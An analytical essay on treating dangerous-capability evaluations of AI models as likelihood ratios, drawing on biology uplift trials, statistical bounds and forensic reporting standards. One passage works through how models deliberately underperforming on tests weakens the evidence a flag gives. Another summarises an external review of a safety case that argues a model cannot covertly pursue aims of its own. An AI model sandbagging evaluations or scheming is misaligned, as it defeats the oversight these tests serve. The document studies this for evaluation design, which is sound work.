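By February 2026, Anthropic had concluded that capability levels set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low. But passing wasn't strong evidence of high risk either, and the company called this the "zone of ambiguity". If every new top model lands in that zone, a rule that requires safeguards unless danger can be ruled out will flag all of them. The flag then has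 a likelihood ratio of 1, though the safeguards may still be worth having.

Ho and Berg had described the same asymmetry eight months earlier. They wrote that a low score on the public biology tests is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a high score is "highly ambiguous". They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in its precautions for Opus 4, because the evidence made the danger plausible but not likely.

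### From the screen to the laboratory

Tests on a computer are quick, but the lower biological threshold concerns what people can do with their hands. Two studies from February 2026, using models of about the same age, show how much the difference between computer tests and hands-on work matters.

Zhang and colleagues had novices work on eight sets of biology problems, either with several AI models or with the internet alone. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long computing task each. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The models alone often did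 better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models.

The problem sets included the virology questions with images and a version of the long virology tasks, both of which Anthropic had used to assess Opus 4. Novices with access to the models gave better answers, which is useful evidence that high scores on such tests aren't just an artefact of how models take exams.

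*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the laboratory trial that Musheno cites, which tested whether novices could also do the work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked four hours a day in a physical laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the main steps in producing a virus. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The models had no safety filters and included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had flagged a month before the trial began.

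The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three quarters of the time. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

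The other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded at this task with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

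After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI makes novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The top of that range is just below the bottom of the range in Zhang and colleagues' study. The comparison is rough because the two teams measured different things in different people. But the AI models were similar, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering questions about biology and doing it.

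Hong and colleagues' records suggest some reasons. Models often recommended the wrong materials for the DNA task, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how a procedure should look. During the trial, those with AI came to think it less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

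For the lower biological threshold, these results suggest that a flag from a computer-based test is weaker evidence than its scores would make it seem. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a test closer to a real attack, in which novices carry out a simulated version of the main steps with and without the model. Hong and colleagues' trial, which took eight weeks, was similar to this.

### Was the flag on Claude Opus 4 false?

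In the trial, novices with access to Opus 4 and its competitors were no more likely to finish the work than novices without access. That result is not strong enough evidence to conclude that Anthropic's flag was a false positive.

Only nine people completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks were far harder than they expected. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

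The main result is only weak evidence against the hypothesis that AI doubled the completion rate. The likelihood ratio is about 2.6, meaning the result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as it is if AI doubled the rate. This assumes, for each hypothesis, the underlying completion rate that best fits the result. Someone who was 80% sure of a doubling beforehand, and thought the only alternative was no effect, should still be about 61% sure afterwards. The result is stronger evidence against a tripling, at about 7 to 1. This calculation leaves out the other results, which mostly favoured AI.

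The trial is also an imperfect measure of the danger. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they worked on separate tasks instead of one continuous project. A real attacker might be more persistent than a paid volunteer, work for longer than eight weeks, or have a trained accomplice. Ho and Berg anticipated that a laboratory trial could overstate or understate the danger for reasons like these.

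Anthropic's own figures don't settle the matter either. The top of the trial's interval, 2.62, is below the uplift of 2.8 that the company had called acceptable in its planning trial, but the company had considered a planning result of 2.53 too close to rule out. Planning scores and completion rates are different measures, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it seems consistent to have found the planning result worrying in May 2025 and to remain worried after the laboratory trial.

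The age of the models also limits the trial, and this is hard to avoid. Anthropic has complained that laboratory studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

### The rate for whole models

A web search in December 2026 found no developer that publishes a false-positive rate for its verdicts on whole models. Anthropic's report on the Opus 4 safeguards discusses "false positives", but these are harmless messages that the company's filters block by mistake.

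How often an evaluation flags a model that is below the threshold depends on how the developer combines the tests, so knowing the false-positive rate of each test wouldn't be enough. Ho and Berg counted ten biological evaluations of Opus 4. Suppose that each of ten tests wrongly flags 10% of models below the threshold, and that the tests are independent. If one flag is enough, a model below the threshold has a 65% chance of being flagged. If all ten tests must agree, the chance is one in ten billion. Developers instead weigh the results together and reach a judgement, whose error rate can't be calculated with a formula.

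An evaluator might estimate the false positive rate by running the whole procedure on models whose true abilities are known. Opus 4 would not work for this, because nine months after its release Anthropic still reported "substantial uncertainty" about whether its models had definitively passed the thresholds they had approached.

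## Can the likelihood ratio of an evaluation be measured?

The direct way to measure a likelihood ratio is to run the evaluation on models whose abilities are already known. An evaluator runs the whole procedure on some models above the threshold and some below it, then counts the flags in each group. If the procedure flags 45 of 50 dangerous models and 5 of 50 harmless ones, the sensitivity is 90%, the false-positive rate is 10%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag is 9.

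Researchers already do this for smaller parts of an evaluation. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) applies the method to automated judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. People label a small set of answers, the judge grades the same set, and comparing the two gives the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Those rates show what the judge will report for any true failure rate:

**reported rate = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true rate**

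A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% will mark 14% of cases as failures when the true figure is 5%. Anyone who knows both rates can calculate the true figure from the 14%.

This works because there are thousands of answers, and a person can read an answer and say whether it is wrong. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) covers a harder case, software that scans the records of AI agents' work for violations. False positives do little damage there, because someone can check the record. Sensitivity is difficult to measure, because an evaluator can estimate it only from records known to contain a violation, and these are scarce when violations are rare. Dangerous models are scarce too, and an evaluator can't confirm from any record whether a flagged model is above the threshold.

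Kaur recommends the direct method for whole evaluations. To measure sensitivity, the evaluator needs a "positive control", a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Sensitivity is of little use without knowing how often the procedure also flags harmless models, which is harder to measure. A procedure that draws harmful output from 90% of unsafe models has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 if it also does so from 85% of safe ones.

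### Models whose abilities are known

Older and weaker models are the easiest harmless cases to find, but they are too easy to classify correctly. A test that never flags a small model from five years ago might still flag half the models just below the threshold, which are the ones evaluators find hard to judge.

The label "harmless" can also be wrong. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model. On a test of finding and exploiting a common kind of memory error, it succeeded 5% of the time. Other researchers then gave the same model better tools, and it succeeded 71% of the time on a single attempt and every time when allowed several. An evaluator who had used it as a known harmless case for hacking would have had to reconsider that label.

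Another possibility is a model that was never trained on the relevant material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small models from scratch, some of them on data filtered to remove texts about dual-use biology. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the main training data. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects but poorly on the biology questions. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge by training on up to 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing kind of text. These models therefore lack the knowledge, whereas a model that only refuses to discuss the material still has it.

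The filtered and unfiltered models are nearly identical except in their knowledge of biology. The unfiltered model is not an example of a dangerous model, however, because O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it got half the questions right on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would get a quarter right. Comparing the two can show whether an evaluation detects knowledge of biology, but not whether it separates models above Anthropic's lower threshold from models below it. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so a model that is harmless alone might be dangerous with a search tool.

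Uplift trials should give the best labels, because uplift is close to what the biological thresholds describe. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) sets out a three-group trial with a threshold for the results. One group writes attack plans with the model, one writes them without it, and one writes them without it on the first day and improves them with it on the second. Plans usually get better with a second day's work, and no group revises its plans without the model, so some of the third group's improvement may not come from the model. A harmless model could therefore be labeled dangerous.

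The label also depends on what the trial asks people to do. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 0.277 on virology questions with AI and 0.051 without it. On the long virology tasks, people with AI scored 0.534 and people without it scored 0.582, so there was no uplift. An evaluator would label the same models dangerous based on the first result and harmless based on the second. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is a better reference standard for the lower threshold, but it did not settle whether its own models crossed that threshold.

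Random labelling errors make a good test look worse than it is. If the imaginary test, with its true ratio of 9, is measured against a reference set in which 20% of the "dangerous" models are really harmless and 10% of the "harmless" ones are really dangerous, the measured sensitivity falls to 74% and the measured false-positive rate rises to 18%, so the ratio appears to be about 4. Labels that come from the same test, or from one much like it, make the test look better than it is, because errors shared by the test and the labels are counted as correct results.

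Hacking may be the most promising place to start, because an attack on a test system either works or doesn't, and evaluators can check which without building a weapon.

### Nine out of ten and none out of twenty

Suppose an evaluator has ten models known to be dangerous and twenty known to be harmless. The evaluation flags nine of the ten and none of the twenty. The observed sensitivity is 90% and the observed false-positive rate is zero, so the observed likelihood ratio is infinite. Taken literally, this would mean that any flag proves a model is dangerous, however low the prior odds.

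Nobody should believe that on the strength of twenty models. A test that wrongly flags 5% of harmless models has a 36% chance of flagging none of twenty. To find out how bad the test could be, the evaluator can look for the highest false-positive rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. If the rate is q, the chance of no flags among n harmless models is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the standard upper bound, which *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026) states in a general form:

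**upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For twenty models, that is 14%. The matching lower bound for sensitivity is the value at which nine or more flags out of ten would happen only 5% of the time, and it is 61%. Dividing 61 by 14 gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, so the evaluator can be at least 90% confident that both do.)

With a prior of 10%, a likelihood ratio of 4.4 gives a 33% probability that a flagged model is dangerous, whereas the observed ratio would give 100%.

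The bound is pessimistic by design, and a middle estimate is much higher. Jeffreys's formula gives a sensitivity of 86% and a false-positive rate of 2.4%, which makes the ratio 36. Laplace's rule gives 18. The data constrain the ratio only weakly, since two respectable conventions differ by a factor of two on the same thirty models. The ratio is probably above 4 and may be far above it.

Testing more harmless models would help most in establishing a higher likelihood ratio. If none of 100 harmless models were flagged, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would fall to 3% and the likelihood ratio supported by the data would rise to about 20. Testing ten times as many dangerous models, with 90 of 100 flagged, would raise it only to 6, because the uncertainty about false positives would remain.

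To show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, the evaluator needs to test 299 harmless models and flag none of them. If one is flagged, the number needed rises to 473. Public repositories hold plenty of harmless models, but nearly all are far too weak to be a useful test. Fewer than 299 models are just below the frontier, and many of those are related. Releases from one developer share training data and methods, so a test that wrongly flags one may well flag the next. Kaur uses a standard correction for test prompts that come in similar groups, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation within it. Applied to twenty models in four families of five, with a correlation of 0.5, the correction leaves the equivalent of about seven independent models. If none were flagged, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be roughly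 35% instead of 14%.

A ratio of about 4 isn't unusual for a tool in real use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) estimates 4.3 for COMPAS, a risk-assessment program used in American criminal justice, in a Florida county where the base rate was 17.3%. At that rate, slightly under half of its flags are right. If the base rate were 1%, a tool would need a ratio of 99 for half its flags to be right. Researchers could estimate the ratio for COMPAS because they could see what the people it scored later did, but evaluators rarely find out whether their verdict on a model was right.

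### The score behind the flag

A flag records only that a score was over the line. The score itself says how far over, and often this matters a great deal. Suppose the imaginary test has a cut-off of 0.80, and that dangerous and harmless models score as follows:

| Score | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 2% | 70% | 0.03 |
| 0.70 to 0.79 | 8% | 20% | 0.4 |
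| 0.80 to 0.84 | 18% | 8% | 2.25 |
| 0.85 to 0.89 | 27% | 1.5% | 18 |
| 0.90 or more | 45% | 0.5% | 90 |

The test still flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, so a flag alone has a likelihood ratio of 9. With a prior of 10%, a flag alone makes the model 50% likely to be dangerous, while a score of 0.81 makes it only 20% likely and a score of 0.93 makes it 91% likely. Mythos 5.1's scores of 0.81 and 0.87 on the long virology tasks both counted as above the threshold. If those tasks behaved like this invented test, the 0.87 would be eight times as strong as evidence of danger as the 0.81.

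Reducing the score to a yes or no can only lose information. Kaur notes more generally that relabelling or reformatting a result cannot add to the evidence in it.

Raising the cut-off is a partial remedy. At 0.90, the likelihood ratio of a flag rises to 90, but the test now misses 55% of dangerous models. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off in systems that flag people for matching enough features of a suspect. Requiring more matches reduces false positives very quickly, but the system also misses more real targets, which offsets some of the gain.

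Counts can mislead in the same way as scores. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer to 520 test prompts. It would fail under a rule that allows no harmful answers. But if an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1% of the time and an acceptable one 0.5%, the unsafe model would give about five on average. By Kaur's formula, a single harmful answer is seven times as probable from the acceptable model, so this failing result is evidence that the model is safe.

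Scores are harder to calibrate than flags, however, because the evaluator needs a separate pair of rates for every band. Estimating the 0.5% in the last row alone would take hundreds of harmless models. The evaluator can instead assume that scores follow a smooth curve and estimate that curve from fewer models. But the ratio for a very high score then depends heavily on the shape of the curve's tail, where there are almost no data.

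### When several tests agree

Three independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, have a combined ratio of 729, which would raise a prior of 2% to 94%. If the three tests are versions of one test and always flag the same models, the combined ratio is still 9 and the probability rises only to 15.5%.

Most sets of tests fall somewhere between. The general rule for two flags is:

**combined ratio = ratio of the first flag × P(F₂ | D, F₁) / P(F₂ | not D, F₁)**

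Here F₁ and F₂ are the flags and D means that the model is dangerous. The second factor depends on how often the second test flags models *that the first has flagged*. Suppose both tests draw on questions that have leaked onto the web. A harmless model that has memorised them triggers the first flag and then has, say, a 60% chance of triggering the second. If a dangerous model has a 95% chance, the second flag multiplies the odds by only 1.6, and the two flags together have a likelihood ratio of 14 instead of 81.

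An evaluator can measure that 60% only on harmless models that the first test flags by mistake. If the false-positive rate is 10%, the test will flag about two of twenty harmless models.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found heavy overlap in a real set of tests. They reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims of their own. The argument relied partly on Gemini 2.5 Pro's poor results on eleven tasks meant to measure how well a model understands and uses facts about its own situation. Nine of the tasks required the model to realise that it had to change a configuration file to finish the job. The reviewers did not treat the eleven results as independent pieces of evidence.

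They also declined to put numbers on likelihood ratios, since the probabilities would be highly subjective and the evidence overlapped. The main disputes, they added, were over whether the tasks measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use. They instead graded the evidence in words, as "moderate confirmation" that the model did badly on the tasks and only "weak confirmation" that it lacked the ability in deployment.

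That seems right for their case, though they still had to think in ratios. They gave little weight to a long strategic task because a model might fail it through poor planning as easily as through poor concealment. The result was nearly as probable under one explanation as under the other, so its likelihood ratio was near 1. More runs of the same task would not have changed the ratio.

The same caution applies inside a single test. If an expert spends a day trying a hundred prompts, each based on the reply to the last, Kaur counts this as one trial. An independent repeat would mean starting again with another expert.

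### Two formal treatments

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how testing keeps up, or fails to keep up, with AI progress. They make three main assumptions:

1. Tests can be put in order along a single scale of danger.
2. At each level y of the scale there is a detection rate r(y), which is higher where evaluators have more or better tests.
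3. The evaluators' estimate of how dangerous a model is equals the highest level at which any test has succeeded.

If a model's true level is y and the threshold is at y\*, only tests between the two can reveal that it has crossed. The chance that they all miss is:

**P(miss) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with u running from y\* to y**

Bova and colleagues illustrate this with hypothetical figures, using a scale from 0 to 10 with the threshold at 5. In the weaker of their two steady testing programmes, the chance of never noticing the crossing is just under 10%. (This is consistent with a detection rate of 0.5, which gives e^−2.5, or 8%.) If testing becomes sparser above level 6, perhaps because nobody has paid for harder tests, the chance of missing the crossing rises to 40%. If the threshold itself lies in the sparsely tested region, the chance is over 80%.

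In the formula, sensitivity also depends on the model's level. With a rate of 0.5, the tests catch 92% of models at level 10 but only 39% at level 6. An evaluator who measures sensitivity on models far above the threshold will therefore overestimate how well the tests catch one that has just crossed it.

This model assumes that there are no false positives. A test for a level above the AI system's true level never produces a flag, so every flag is correct, its likelihood ratio is infinite, and the prior is irrelevant. Bova and colleagues made this assumption to keep the mathematics tractable, and they acknowledge that false positives are plausible in practice. They also warn that developers under deadline pressure may dismiss early signs of danger as false positives. That worry is reasonable, but it is hard to tell whether such a dismissal is correct or merely convenient unless someone has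 measured the false-positive rate.

In their 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead test whether a capability is absent. Their simplest test requires 59 failures in a row to show that the true success rate is below 5%, and it assumes that the trials are independent.

They also give a sequential version, which lets evaluators stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. It uses a running likelihood ratio, a method Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 5% from one of 1%. Each failure is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, times as probable at the lower rate, and each success is five times as probable at the higher one. The evaluator starts with a ratio of 1, multiplies it by 1.04 for each failure and divides it by 5 for each success. Stopping when the ratio reaches 19 to 1 in either direction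 keeps both kinds of error near 5%. Seventy-two straight failures are enough to clear the model, and a single success raises the number of failures needed by 39.

For a model with a true rate of 1%, this takes about 107 attempts on average, compared with 181 for a fixed plan with the same error rates. The reduction is close to the 40% that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi give as the maximum when the capability is absent.

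They add corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error by the number of capabilities. With four capabilities and an overall error of 5%, each gets 1.25%, and the number of failures needed for each rises from 59 to 86. They also applied their tools to published evaluations and found that several widely cited reports of a missing capability rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them.

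These requirements limit the chance of clearing a model that has the capability, but tightening them wrongly flags more models that lack it. A harmless model with a true success rate of 1% has a 55% chance of failing 59 times in a row but only a 42% chance of failing 86 times. A statistical power calculation can measure this tradeoff, but not how often a model succeeds at the test tasks while remaining below the capability threshold, because the calculation defines "capable" as capable of the test tasks. If the test is much easier than the real task, a thousand trials will estimate the success rate precisely but leave the false-positive rate unknown.

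### Abilities the test does not bring out

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only a lower limit on what a model can do, since a model that fails might have succeeded with better tools or further training. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence takes nearly the opposite view of tests for help with biological weapons. It treats a model's failure as reassuring and its success as ambiguous, much as Ho and Berg did.

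The two views mostly concern different tests. An easy test might flag 98% of dangerous models and 70% of harmless ones. A flag would multiply the odds of danger by only 1.4, but a clean result would divide them by 15. A hard test might flag 30% of dangerous models and 1% of harmless ones. A flag would multiply the odds by 30, and a clean result would lower them by less than a third. Barnett and Thiergart's warning still applies to the easy test, because a clean result is informative only if the model was showing what it could do.

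Suppose evaluators use poor tools with every model, so that the imaginary test flags half as many dangerous models and half as many harmless ones as before. Its sensitivity drops to 45% and its false-positive rate to 5%. The likelihood ratio for a flag is still 9, but a clean result now multiplies the odds of danger by 0.58 instead of 0.11. With a prior of 10%, a model that passes has a 6% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.2%.

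Deliberate underperformance has a different effect, because a model below the threshold has no dangerous ability to hide. If half of the dangerous models that the test would have flagged underperform, sensitivity again falls to 45%, but the false-positive rate stays at 10%, so the likelihood ratio for a flag drops to 4.5. If 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test now flags 45 of them and the same 90 harmless models, so a flagged model has a 33% chance of being dangerous instead of 50%. If nine in ten underperformed, the test would flag 9% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, and a flag would be very slight evidence that the model was harmless.

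This arithmetic applies to someone who knows only that the test flagged the model. An evaluator who has watched the model carry out a difficult attack has much better evidence, and negative results from other models don't weaken it.

Kaur points out that sensitivity measured on a reference model is too high for a new model if the reference model shows its ability when tested and the new one holds back. Some researchers propose training models on the dangerous task to bring out any ability they are hiding. Barnett and Thiergart think this could work for abilities that people already have, such as exploiting known kinds of software flaw, but not for abilities beyond those of any human, because nobody could write the training examples.

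## How should a positive result be reported?

Some forensic scientists rejected the 50/50 prior, and European standards now recommend reporting the likelihood ratio alone. The scientist states two competing accounts of what happened, reports how much more probable the findings are under one than under the other, and leaves the prior to the court. An evaluator can report a flag the same way, but first has to settle what the two accounts are and who will supply the prior in place of a court.

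### The forensic rules

The shoeprint committee of ENFSI, the European forensic science network, favoured equal priors in 2006. ENFSI (2015) took the opposite position in its *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science*, which asks scientists to report the probability of the findings given each account, never the probability of an account given the findings. The Forensic Science Regulator's current guidance for England and Wales, *Forensic science activities* (2026), has the same four requirements as ENFSI's: balance, logic, robustness and transparency. It is also broadly compatible with the international standard on forensic interpretation published by ISO (2025).

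Balance means considering at least two accounts, because a finding that fits one may fit another equally well. When a suspect has offered no account, the Regulator advises experts not to write that the findings are "consistent with" the prosecution's case. Evaluators should avoid the phrase too, because a high score on virology questions is consistent both with a model that could help a novice make a weapon and with one that memorised the answers.

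The choice of alternative can inflate the ratio. ENFSI warns that comparing the prosecution's account with "he has nothing to do with it" may give the largest possible number, and says scientists should choose the accounts most relevant to the case. Similarly, an evaluator could get an enormous ratio by comparing "the model is above the threshold" with "the model knows no biology". For a new frontier model, the relevant alternative is that it is strong but somewhat below the threshold.

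Scientists should also decide which competing accounts they will compare, and how probable each possible finding would be under each account, before they examine anything. ENFSI gives the example of a person accused of kicking in a double-glazed window. The scientist expects to find many fragments from both panes on the suspect's clothes, but finds only two, both matching the same pane. Switching then to the question of whether the two fragments came from that pane would be misleading, because the evidence for that might be strong even though the shortage of glass counts against the accusation. An evaluator would make the same mistake by predicting that a dangerous model would help novices in a laboratory, finding only that the model being tested answers virology questions well, and then reporting strong evidence that it knows virology.

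Both bodies provide a scale for putting the ratio into words:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI: support for the first account | Forensic Science Regulator: findings if the first account is true |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | none | no more probable |
| 2 to 10 | weak | slightly more probable (from about 3) |
| 10 to 100 | moderate | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | moderately strong | much more probable |
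| 1,000 to 10,000 | strong | very much more probable |
| 10,000 to 1 million | very strong | not on the scale |
| Over 1 million | extremely strong | not on the scale |

The imaginary test's likelihood ratio of 9 counts as weak support on ENFSI's scale. In the earlier example, a flag from a developer who flags every model that isn't clearly below the threshold had a ratio of about 2.5, which is probably no help at all on the Regulator's scale. The Regulator also doubts that a single observation could have a ratio above 1,000 unless a large, relevant body of data supports it. An expert has to choose words that fit the ratio, and nobody may infer a ratio from the words.

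### Who should supply the prior?

Whoever makes the decision should supply the prior, according to *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*. In a trial that is the jury rather than the geneticist, and at an inquest it is the coroner.

An outside tester such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute usually knows its own results well, but it may know little about how the developer trained the model or how the model performs in daily use, and somebody else decides whether to release it. If the tester raises its estimate that the model has the dangerous capability because the previous model came close to the threshold, and the developer then does the same, they have counted that fact twice. The tester should therefore report the likelihood ratio.

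Leaving the prior to a developer is riskier than leaving it to a jury, though, because the developer makes money from the release. A tester can reduce this risk by publishing the posterior for several priors, so that a developer who wants to rely on a very low one has to choose it in public. Sometimes a tester also gives an overall verdict, whether or not it was asked to. METR did this when it judged GPT-5.6 Sol to be below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold. The tester is then weighing evidence beyond its own test, as a coroner does, which is fine as long as it explains, as METR did, how much of the verdict comes from that other evidence.

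A developer deciding on release needs a prior. In *Bayesian reasoning and the prior in court*, Meester and Stevens (2024) argue that decisions should not rest on likelihood ratios alone, and that a prior is necessary even though attempts to quantify it generally fail. Depending on the prior, a model flagged by the imaginary test can be anywhere from probably below the threshold to almost certainly above it. A developer who publishes only the likelihood ratio of 9 therefore hasn't explained its decision to release or withhold the model.

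Meester and Stevens think the prior must take account of context. Dahlman and Kolflaath, in *Presumed prior, contextual prior, and bizarre consequences*, object that Meester and Stevens never explain how. (The idea may mean that the prior should be higher for someone accused of a crime in a small village than for someone accused in a large city.) This objection seems less serious for AI models, because a developer can name the context: how far the previous model fell short, how much the new one has improved, and at what. For example, a developer might write, "We put the prior at 10%, because the last model failed in these three ways and the new one is only moderately better." Readers may disagree with that figure, but they can dispute the reasons given for it.

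Developers should publish the prior and the likelihood ratio separately, so that readers can combine the ratio with their own prior. If a regulator or customer knows that the previous model was close to the threshold, and then reads in the system card that the developer judges the new one to be above it, they may count the previous model's result twice, once in their own prior and again through the developer's judgment. Similarly, a jury at a murder trial may treat a coroner's homicide ruling as new evidence, although it rests partly on facts that the jury will hear anyway.

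### A model report

An outside tester's report on a flag from the imaginary test might read as follows. All the details are invented.

1. We tested whether Model X is above the threshold. A model is above it if novices who use the model are at least twice as likely to complete a set of virology procedures in a laboratory as novices who have only web search. We did not test whether anyone would misuse the model or whether its safeguards work.
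2. The alternative we considered is that Model X is a strong new model that falls short of the threshold.
3. Before testing, we decided that a score of 0.80 or more on our virology tasks, in a single run, would count as a flag. Model X scored 0.84.
4. We had already run the same procedure on ten models that laboratory trials had placed above the threshold and twenty that trials had placed below it. We flagged nine of the ten and two of the twenty.
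5. We therefore estimate the sensitivity at 90% (95% interval 55% to 99.7%) and the false-positive rate at 10% (1% to 32%).
6. A flag is about 9 times as probable if Model X is above the threshold as it is if Model X is below it. Our data are compatible with a ratio from 2.4 to 34.
7. This does not mean that Model X is 9 times as likely to be above the threshold as below it. That also depends on how likely it was to be above the threshold before the test, on which we take no position.
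8. We would withdraw the flag if the record showed that Model X had found the answers online. If we tested another twenty models just below the threshold and flagged none of them, our estimate of the ratio would double to 18. A laboratory trial of Model X would be better evidence than this test.

The report would end with a table for readers who have a prior in mind:

| Prior probability | Prior odds | Posterior if the ratio is 9 | If it is 2.4 | If it is 34 |
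|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 15.5% | 5% | 41% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 50% | 21% | 79% |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 69% | 38% | 89% |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 97% | 91% | 99% |

The 95% interval for the ratio comes from a standard approximation, in which the natural logarithm of the ratio has a standard error of √(1/9 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/20), or about 0.68. The interval runs from 9 / 3.8 to 9 × 3.8, or about 2.4 to 34. The approximation is rough with so few models, but the wide interval shows how uncertain an estimate from thirty known cases is.

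The Forensic Science Regulator would probably class thirty cases as limited data. An expert with limited data should give only the order of magnitude and the matching words, because jurors may take an exact figure as more precise than the expert intended. For this test, that would mean reporting "between 3 and 10 times as probable". But that band is much narrower than the interval from 2.4 to 34, so it would suggest more precision than the data support. It seems better to print the whole interval.

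The seventh item follows a warning that the Regulator recommends for every report of this kind. The table has no row for a prior of 50% because of experiments on how people read likelihood ratios.

### A recent system card, item by item

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains some of these items for its lower biological threshold:

| Item | What the system card gives |
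|---|---|
| Threshold | a definition in words: significant help to people with basic technical training |
| Flagging rule | a mark for each automated test, but an overall judgement in place of a rule for combining them |
| Result | scores, and ratings from biologists and chemists |
| Models of known ability | comparisons with earlier models, whose own status is uncertain |
| Sensitivity and false-positive rate | none |
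| Likelihood ratio | none |
| Prior | reasons but no number: the model is generally more capable than earlier ones that Anthropic already treated as over the threshold |
| Posterior | "may cross" in the detailed assessment, firmer wording in the summary |
| What would change the conclusion | doubts about particular tests, such as the scoring of the DNA test |

The card is better than the model report in one respect, the variety of its evidence. It also reports how much the chemists disagreed about the model. The Regulator similarly requires forensic experts to state how widely other experts' opinions are likely to differ.

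Anthropic's reporting omits everything that depends on error rates. Anthropic alone shouldn't be blamed for this, since no developer appears to publish such rates, and nobody has thirty models whose abilities have been established in a laboratory trial. But a developer could supply several of the items now by stating its prior as a range, deciding beforehand how it will combine the tests, and using the same wording in the summary as in the detailed assessment.

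It could also give an interval for every score that it compares with a threshold. In forensic chemistry, the Regulator allows an expert to report that a sample exceeded a legal limit only if the whole uncertainty interval lies above the limit. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one virology task, where the threshold was 0.80. If that score were the share of correct answers to 100 independent questions, the interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.89. The forensic rule protects people from wrongful conviction. A developer who is more afraid of missing a dangerous model may want the opposite rule, but readers need the interval under either one.

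### Whose likelihood ratio is it?

When a person applies Bayes' rule, they multiply their own prior odds by their own likelihood ratio. Forensic reports present the expert's ratio for readers to use instead. In *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, Lund and Iyer (2017), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that Bayesian decision theory does not justify this substitution, because the theory describes how people should revise their own beliefs, not how to pass a number to someone else.

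This would be a quibble if everybody had to arrive at the same ratio, but they don't. Each account usually covers several scenarios, and the ratio depends on how much weight a person gives to each of them:

**LR = Σ wᵢLᵢ / Σ vⱼMⱼ**

Each L is the probability of the finding in one scenario that belongs to the first account, and each w is the weight of that scenario. The w's add up to 1. The M's and v's are defined the same way for the second account.

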